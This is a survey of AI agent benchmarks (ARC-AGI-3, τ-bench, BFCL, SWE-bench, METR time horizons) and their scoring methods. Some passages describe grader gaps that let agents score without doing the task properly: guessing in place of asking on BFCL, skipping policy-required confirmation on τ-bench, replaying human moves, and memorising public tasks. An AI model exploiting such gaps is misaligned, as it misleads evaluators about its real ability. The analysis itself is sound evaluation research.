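All these simulators give the agent instructions, and most use objects or software described in a language model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes both advantages. Its 135 small games use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games also contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

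Each game has at least six levels. The first introduces the basic rules and is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it. Later levels combine rules the player found earlier, so an agent has to keep what it learned on one level to do well on the next.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. So its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person would solve any particular game.

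The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. For a level that people complete in *h* actions and the agent completes in *a*:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* ÷ *a*)²

The human figure comes from the middle of the group who finished the level. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, an agent that matched the human figure on the first three and finished no others would score (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%.

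At release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the official test, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. These models must have left most levels unfinished, because the squared penalty alone can't explain such low scores. The test stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as people on a level, and an agent that finished every level just within that limit would still score 4%.

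The official test gives the model no tools and only a short general instruction. With a harness that researchers had built while looking at some of the public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation concludes that models can perceive the grids well enough and that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

*DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that the visual format matters more than this. It rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The text versions weren't exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The two findings may also be compatible, if a harness can give the model a strategy for reading the grid that it doesn't find alone.

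Much of the later research uses the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). *VISTA* and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) use them too. The Foundation does not accept scores on these games as evidence of general progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### What a reset removes

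ALFWorld starts a new game for every task, WebArena uses scripts to return its websites to a fixed starting state, and OSWorld restores a saved snapshot. Without these resets, one task could spoil another. For example, if an agent bought shampoo in one WebArena task, the correct answer to another task's question about the last shampoo purchase would change. Resets also let testers run tasks in any order or in parallel, and compare agents from the same starting state.

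After a reset, most of what the agent learned about that task's situation is useless. The cloth may be in a different place, and the order it placed no longer exists. Knowledge of how the environment works stays valid, though. WebArena's menus are the same in every task, and its templates produce an average of 3.3 tasks each, so notes from one task could well help with another. *Environment Maps* uses this by giving agents a structured description of each site. But in an ordinary run, the harness clears the agent's context along with the environment, and no task depends on anything from an earlier one. So WebArena and OSWorld at most allow persistent memory, and don't require it. Researchers have since replayed existing simulators as streams of tasks, which a later section covers.

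Some tasks that look like tests of memory instead test how well an agent searches a simulated history. WebArena's user has past purchases, and the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* depends on an old report. The agent never saw these events happen and reads about them during the task, so it doesn't need to have stored anything.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* explains that the reset action in ARC-AGI-3 restarts only the current level and counts as a move. The board returns to its starting position, but the agent can keep everything it has worked out about the rules. An agent that forgot the rules would have to use more actions to rediscover them, which would lower its score.

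This makes ARC-AGI-3 the only simulator here whose tasks are built around transfer from one level to the next. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of that transfer, because no official run starts an agent on a late level without having it play the earlier ones. The designers also tried to prevent transfer between games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

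### Training and testing in the same simulator

ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop all come with training tasks, and researchers commonly train a model on those and test it on the rest. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in certain respects. ALFWorld's test tasks take place in new rooms but use the same six task types and commands. ScienceWorld's test tasks include some substances, plants and animals that are left out of training, but the 30 tasks are the same. WebShop's test instructions are a random sample from the same pool as its training instructions, and Yao and colleagues suggest that later work could reserve whole product categories for testing.

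*EDGE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained in this way with much larger general models that were given only a prompt. GRPO is a standard training method that rewards successful runs, and EDGE adds written lessons from earlier runs during training.

| Model | Preparation | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 48.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompt only | 60.3% | 35.9% |
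| Qwen2.5-7B | prompt only | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | training with GRPO | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | prompt only | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | training with EDGE | 79.7% | 65.6% |

The smallest model went from almost complete failure to beating both general models. This is good evidence that the training works and that the model can handle new rooms and shopping requests, but weak evidence that it has become better at household planning or using websites in general. It could have learned much of what it needed from the simulator's fixed commands and page layouts. Scores for trained and prompted models measure different things, even when they appear in the same column.

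Researchers have to test an agent in a different environment to learn how far its skill extends. In 2022, Yao and colleagues ran their WebShop models on the real Amazon and eBay sites with 100 instructions and no further training. The model with the highest average reward in the simulator succeeded 25% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, compared with 28.7% in the simulator. These results are encouraging, but the task was still shopping, and a small program translated the real pages into the simulator's simple format. ALFWorld's move from text to 3D changed more, and the success rate fell much further.

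A model given only a prompt may also have been trained on these tasks. ALFWorld and WebShop have been public for years, and their tasks are easy to generate and check, which makes them convenient for training. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones.

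## Tool-calling benchmarks, from single function calls to conversations with a simulated user

Agents can also operate software without clicking through its pages. Many programs have an API (application programming interface), a set of functions that other programs can call. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), tests of this skill first checked whether a model wrote a valid call, and later whether a series of calls completed a task. Some newer tests add a simulated customer the agent has to question, a written policy, or tools the agent must first find.

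### Checking the calls

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench from 16,464 APIs, an unusually large set of tools. The APIs come from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish functions for weather, sport, finance and other uses. The researchers showed ChatGPT the documentation for a few APIs at a time and had it write instructions that would require those APIs. The full set is far too large for a prompt, so a separate search program can suggest relevant APIs for each instruction.

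The results of these functions change over time, and an instruction can be completed in many ways, so there is no fixed answer key. ChatGPT judges whether the agent completed the instruction (the pass rate) and which of two attempts is better (the win rate). It agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time on pass rate and 80.3% on win rate.

Both the tools and the grader were unstable. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried the functions again for *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. The grader also passed every attempt at a task it had labelled unsolvable. In three runs of one method on the same 200 tasks, it marked only 17 to 22 answers correct, but the pass rates were between 46.5% and 55%.

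The replacement looks for a saved response to each call, then tries the real function, and if both fail, has GPT-4 Turbo imitate the function from its documentation. It also keeps only the 765 of 1,100 test tasks that a panel of models judged solvable. These changes make results easier to repeat, but some tool responses are now a language model's guesses.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) can grade a single call without running it. Suppose the bookshop agent should call a function that changes an address, with order number 5512 and the destination "office". The grader converts the agent's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values, and compares these parts with the expected call. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method accepts arguments in a different order but strictly checks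 their types. The call would fail if it used the wrong function or gave 5512 as text instead of a number. Patil, Mao and colleagues, in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, chose this method because it can cover thousands of functions with few resources.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists the types of single-turn prompt. A "simple" prompt offers one function, a "multiple" prompt offers several to choose from, and a "parallel" prompt requires several calls. "Irrelevance" prompts offer only functions that don't fit, so the model should call none. Later versions of the leaderboard added user-contributed prompts, then multi-turn conversations (version 3), then web search and memory (version 4). The single calls no longer challenge strong models much, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on them and still fail the longer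 conversations.

Those conversations come from 800 scripts. The grader runs the agent's calls and a reference set of calls in a simulated environment. After each turn, it compares the two resulting states and checks that the agent has obtained all the information the reference calls returned. The agent has to pass these checks on every turn.

In half of the scripts, one turn lacks a value or function the agent needs. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy shares without naming the company. The agent should ask which company, but *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the grader skips this turn. An agent that guesses therefore loses nothing on it. The script supplies the missing information on the next turn whatever the agent does. If the agent asks a second question later, it gets no reply and fails.

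Liu and Han built a fairer measure from 223 pairs of turns that differ only in whether the information is present. The score averages how often a model acts when it should and how often it holds back when it should, so always acting and always asking both score 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%, the highest of seven models, though several others were within the margin of error. On the same incomplete scripts, it ranked sixth under the official grader, with 32.7%. Adding a one-line instruction not to ask questions raised GPT-5.4's official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three of the four categories but did not detectably improve its decisions.

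### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play a customer, because a scripted user can't answer an unexpected question. A hidden instruction gives the model the customer's identity and goal. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. It has to learn what the customer wants through conversation, and the customer can't see its tool calls.

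The retail part has 115 tasks, 15 tools and a database of 1,000 orders. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and 2,000 reservations. An agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages.

In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. A successful agent could proceed like this:

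1. It asks for her name and postcode and uses them to find her customer number.
2. It reads her order and finds the three items.
3. It looks up the other versions of the pet bed and chair and works out that exchanging them would save $41.64. Returning the bottle would save $54.04.
4. It tells her both amounts and explains that she can have only one of the two.
5. She chooses the return, and the agent asks her to confirm it.
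6. It calls the return function with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

When the customer ends the conversation, the grader compares the database with the one correct final state, where the only change is the bottle's return. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The attempt scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

An agent would fail if it exchanged the pet bed first or returned the bottle without mentioning the $41.64. But an agent that skipped the confirmation in step 5 would pass, even though the policy requires it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The grader enforces the policy rules that affect the final database but misses some of the rules about how to treat the customer.

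This kind of grading needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome. The researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, inspected the ones it rarely solved, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. A later section covers the scoring faults that remained.

τ-bench also tested agents without the policy. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where most of the rules are common sense, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, which have detailed rules on baggage and refunds. The airline score is therefore much better evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules.

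### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A customer service agent may handle the same kind of request thousands of times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If testers run a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, they can estimate it as:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

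Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For example, four runs form six pairs. If three of the runs succeeded, three of those pairs consist of two successes, so the task's pass^2 is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task.

An agent's pass^8, its average chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row, depends on how its success rate varies across tasks as well as on its average score. If it succeeds at every task 80% of the time, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If it always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 60% of the time, its average score is still 80%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.6⁸) ÷ 2, or about 51%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always solves. For a given average score, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally difficult for the agent.

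This effect was large in GPT-4o's retail results. Its average success rate was about 61%, which raised to the eighth power is 2%, but its measured pass^8 was just under 25%. That is still far below 61%, so the agent often failed at tasks that it could sometimes do. An agent whose pass^8 is close to its average fails mostly on the same tasks each time, perhaps because it lacks a skill or because those tasks are faulty.

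### Later versions of τ-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom part in which the customer has tools too. If a customer's mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't change that setting itself and has to get the customer to check the phone and turn airplane mode off. The agent has 13 tools and the customer has 30.

A program builds these tasks by combining small faults, each with a function that creates it, the calls that fix it and a check that the fix worked. It produced 2,285 solvable tasks, and the researchers selected 114 of them. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of those 114, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

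To find out how much of the difficulty came from guiding the customer, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without one, giving the agent all the tools and a written description of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25, but both models still did badly on tasks that required many actions.

In March 2026, Sierra, which develops τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which adds voice conversations and a large collection of company documents. It also corrects tasks in the older parts, so scores from before and after the release may not be comparable.

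The voice part reuses the older tasks but adds accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, voice agents often fail at the start of a call, because one misheard letter in a name or email address prevents them from identifying the customer.

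*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the document part, which is set in a bank. It has 97 tasks and 698 documents on products, procedures and internal rules. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent has to find a tool's description before it can call the tool. For instance, if a customer has lost a wallet, the agent may have to learn from the documents that it should cancel a card instead of freezing it, and then find the tool for cancelling cards.

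The best agent at release, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of these tasks, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Even with exactly the documents each task required, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 39.7%. A task requires 18.6 documents on average, and agents often misapplied the rules in those documents.

### Mistakes by the simulated customer

A simulated customer makes it easy to repeat a conversation many times, but it can also cause an attempt to fail through no fault of the agent. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted its own instructions.

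| Part of τ²-bench | Conversations checked | With any customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If these error rates held for every agent, even a perfect one would score about 87% on the airline tasks. The errors also lower pass^k more than the average score, because one customer error in eight attempts can make the whole set fail. The telecom customer made fewer errors, probably because its phone limits what the customer can do and supplies the facts the customer reports. But these samples are small, and a stronger model might make fewer errors in any of the roles.

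A simulated customer who makes no errors can also be unrealistic. *τ-Voice* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated callers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. But Yao and colleagues point out that some of the simulated customers' mistakes are realistic. In one of their tasks, the customer approved the agent's choice of lamp without checking its features, as real customers also do.

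The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects comparisons between papers. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, so a difference between their scores could come from the simulated customer as well as from the agent.

### Real servers and realistic requests

The tools in τ-bench are small functions written for the test. Many benchmarks since 2025 instead use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides tools in this format. Because the format is standard, testers can connect an agent to existing servers for maps, code repositories or databases.

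*MCP-Universe* (2025) has 231 tasks on 11 real servers. Some questions have answers that change over time, so its graders fetch the current answer while the test runs. GPT-5 completed 44.2% of the tasks in 2025, according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks for 36 servers with 220 tools. In each task, the agent has access to between 6 and 37 tools. It needs about four on average, and the others are plausible distractors. The requests contain no tool names. Almost every task requires at least two servers, and later calls often use the results of earlier ones.

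A language model grades the final answer against a list of factual claims, giving half credit for claims the answer gets partly right. An answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit, so it can pass while missing one claim in four. Meta's Muse Spark scored highest, at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1%. Their margins of error overlap, and switching to another grading model changed scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points, so their order is uncertain.

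An automated diagnosis attributed 63.3% of the failures to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining results wrongly. The rest involved the tool calls themselves. Some models made no calls, including OpenAI's o3 Pro in 40% of its failed attempts.

WildToolBench focuses on how people phrase requests. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, studied logs of real conversations and found that users combine several requests in one message, leave out details they gave earlier and switch between tasks and small talk. The benchmark has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Language models generated the conversations from examples in the logs, and people checked and corrected the tool calls. The grader accepts any order of calls that respects the dependencies between them.

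None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. The scores are low partly because all four tasks must succeed. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 61% of the individual tasks. At that rate, four independent tasks would all succeed 14% of the time, close to its actual score of 14.5%. The models are old by now, with GPT-5 among the newest.

The drop in completion rate within a conversation is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 78% of first tasks but 50% of fourth tasks. Later tasks can rely on details from earlier messages, so the drop could reflect harder tasks as well as trouble with longer conversations. A later section discusses experiments on transfer that use WildToolBench.

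### Tools that fail, change or must be found

Together, these benchmarks thoroughly test which tools an agent chooses, what arguments it passes and in what order it calls them. τ-bench adds policies that an agent couldn't guess. But most of the tasks are short.

| Benchmark | Tools available to the agent | Length of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| WildToolBench | a selection from about 1,600 | 1.9 steps on average |
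| τ²-bench, telecom | 13, plus 30 that the customer controls | 1 to 12 actions |
| τ-Knowledge | 14, plus 51 in the documents | 9.5 calls on average, at most 33 |
| MCP-Atlas | 6 to 37 | 9.8 calls on average |

By comparison, an agent can make hundreds of calls on a single OSWorld 2.0 task. Agents can take many more steps than a correct solution needs, but few of these tasks require a long trajectory.

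Benchmarks test tool failures less systematically than tool choice. MCP-Atlas uses live services, so agents encounter usage limits and temporary errors, and failure to recover from an error accounted for about 10% of the diagnosed failures. But those errors happen by chance and may differ between agents. Guo and colleagues ran a controlled test to show that ToolBench was unstable. They disabled up to half of its working tools, and scores fell considerably. They then built a system that hides such failures. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) similarly uses only servers that keep no state between calls, to make its results reproducible.

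None of these suites systematically tests a tool whose behaviour changes after the agent has learned to use it. MCP-Atlas fixes the version of every server. The Berkeley scripts that withhold a function and supply it a turn later come closest, but the function itself doesn't change.

Benchmarks cover learning about tools somewhat more. ToolBench includes APIs that are absent from its training data, so a model has to work from their documentation. In τ-Knowledge, the agent has to find the documentation first. ToolSandbox, which *Agent-Reflex* describes, has tools that depend on one another in ways the agent must work out. All three benchmarks provide the tools, and none requires an agent to write a new one and keep it for later tasks.

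Such an agent would also need memory that lasts between sessions, which most of these suites don't provide. In τ-Knowledge, notes on the bank's 51 hidden tools could save an agent a lot of searching on its next task, but each task starts afresh. Version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard is the main exception, because its memory tasks have the model use a separate store. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B scored 47.1% on these tasks when the store was a running summary, 15.5% when it was a database searched by meaning, and 14.2% when it was a list of labelled entries. The average of 25.6% therefore depends heavily on which kinds of store the testers include. Other benchmarks, covered later, make tool tasks depend directly on what happened in earlier sessions.

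## Software tasks in real code, and task length measured in human time

Most correct solutions in the tool-calling suites take about ten calls or fewer. Programming tasks can be much longer and still be easy to grade, because automated tests can check the finished code regardless of how the agent wrote it. Researchers can also time skilled programmers on the same tasks and compare those times with the agents' results.

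### Fixing reported bugs

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers resolved by changing the code and adding tests. The agent gets the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix, but not the new tests.

Suppose the bookshop's software were one of these projects, and a user had reported that postcodes beginning with zero lose the zero when staff export a customer list. An attempt could go like this:

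1. The agent searches the code for the export function and finds that it converts postcodes to numbers.
2. It writes a short script that exports the postcode 01234, and sees 1234 in the output.
3. It changes the function to keep postcodes as text.
4. It runs the project's existing tests, finds that it has broken the export of blank postcodes, and corrects that too.
5. The harness runs the developers' new tests, which failed on the old code and should now pass.
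6. The harness also runs tests that passed on the old code, to check that they still pass.

The agent solves the task only if all these tests pass. The grade doesn't depend on how many steps the agent took or on anything about the code that the tests don't check. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes that recent agents wrote.

Some of the issues in the original SWE-bench were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original benchmark, writing each fix in one step from files that a search program chose. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks in 2024, and scores have since passed 80%.

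The reviewers also estimated that an experienced developer would need under 15 minutes to fix 196 of the 500 tasks and over an hour for only 45. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore mostly evidence that an agent can make short fixes.

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, some of which are private company codebases. The developers' own fixes average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5 solved 23.3% at release, and OpenAI reported 56.8% on the public tasks for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

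Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as setting up a web server, recovering the password of a locked archive and training a text classifier. Each task runs on an isolated simulated computer, and tests check its state at the end. OpenAI reported 77.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex, also in February 2026. With so few tasks, the margin of error is up to nine points either way, and the harness also has a large effect on the score. Newer models have very likely passed the February scores on both benchmarks.

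### Turning results into a time horizon

If one agent solves 57% of SWE-bench Pro and another solves 77% of Terminal-Bench, the scores don't show which can handle longer work. METR's time horizon expresses results in human working time instead. Until November 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR calculates the horizon as follows:

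1. It pays skilled professionals to do each task, usually with the same instructions as the agent.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours would average to two hours. If there is no reliable time for a task, an expert usually estimates one.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. People review attempts that look like cheating.
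4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve that METR (2026) uses can be written as:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by the same number. The fit uses the values of *h* and β that make the agent's results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

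Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For a one-hour task, it gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), or 80%. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve, with β = 0.5, would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

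An agent with a four-hour horizon can succeed every time at some four-hour tasks and fail every time at others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on an earlier suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

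### Horizons on the old and new task suites

The 228-task suite gave the estimates below. The first four come from METR (2026), and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
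| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough for it. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

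Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite of longer and harder tasks on 20 November 2026. They put the 50% horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes recent models as able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, since a model can succeed at some tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

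In March 2026, Cotra guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November estimate is well below that, but the forecast was about tasks like those in the old suite, so the estimate isn't a clean test of it. The new figure also depends heavily on expert judgment, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal.

### Tasks that need judgment

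Developers can train models by trial and error on any task that a program can grade, so rapid progress on such tasks might not carry over to work where feedback is slow or unclear, such as choosing a research direction. METR's update included a few tasks of this sort, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

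However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Apparently, METR still might not use a design that reaches that level. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a growth rate comparable to the one for checkable tasks.

### Tasks of two minutes and thirty minutes are about equally hard

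METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on results from 26 AI models and the 228 older tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it and how often, using human time as a guide, and estimated the shape of the curve relating time to difficulty from the data.

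The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

One reason could be that people spend time on things other than the task itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's review of 50 recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That could increase the measured length of an easy task without making it harder for a model.

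Nguyen and Fithian checked their method by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their method did better than a version of METR's on all 12 of their measures. The two methods' estimates differ most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But the conversion curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than any in the data.

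The choice of curve can have odd effects on the time horizon, even for a strong model. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were better than the real ones. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

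A good fit also explains little about why agents fail on longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve to results on mathematical programming problems, then fitted a second curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models similarly. The resulting horizons summarise performance on those problems and depend on which people and problems the researchers used.

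### Objections to the human times and the choice of tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects that most of the progress in 2025 fell in the range of task lengths between one and four hours, where METR's suite had only 14 tasks. METR accepts that individual estimates are imprecise and says it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. METR's main claim is about growth over several orders of magnitude, which a few misjudged tasks would hardly affect.

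METR's later changes to the suite support part of each position. When METR expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, so growth was still rapid, but its measured speed depended somewhat on the tasks.

Witkin also argues that models may have memorised solutions to public tasks. METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks in the larger suite. Most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from four machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

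The human times are harder to defend. Witkin points out that METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, had times from only about three successful attempts per task in the original suite, and paid testers by the hour. Bonuses rewarded speed, but the largest went only to the fastest person on each task. On issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.

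METR describes its horizon as the time a task would take someone with little context, such as a new hire or freelancer. This definition largely resolves the complaint about the engineers, as long as readers don't take "two hours" to mean two hours of work by an expert on a familiar project.

If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform, because specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. The horizon would then have grown more slowly than METR estimates. This is hard to rule out because people had provided usable times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the expanded suite. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the long estimates could distort the acceleration it measured in 2025.

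Random errors also affect the measured task lengths. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are probably overestimates, since large errors are more common among extreme values. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%.

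In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could alter the doubling time.

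*BRIDGE* (2026) points out that every new benchmark needs its own study of human times, and proposes estimating those times from how well models do on the tasks. That would be much cheaper, but the estimates may be unreliable, because in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, it is hard to tell a 3-minute task from a 30-minute one by a model's results.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

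The tasks in METR's older suite are self-contained, have clear goals and rarely penalize a single mistake. Witkin notes that in METR's original 2025 results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are old now, but METR also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

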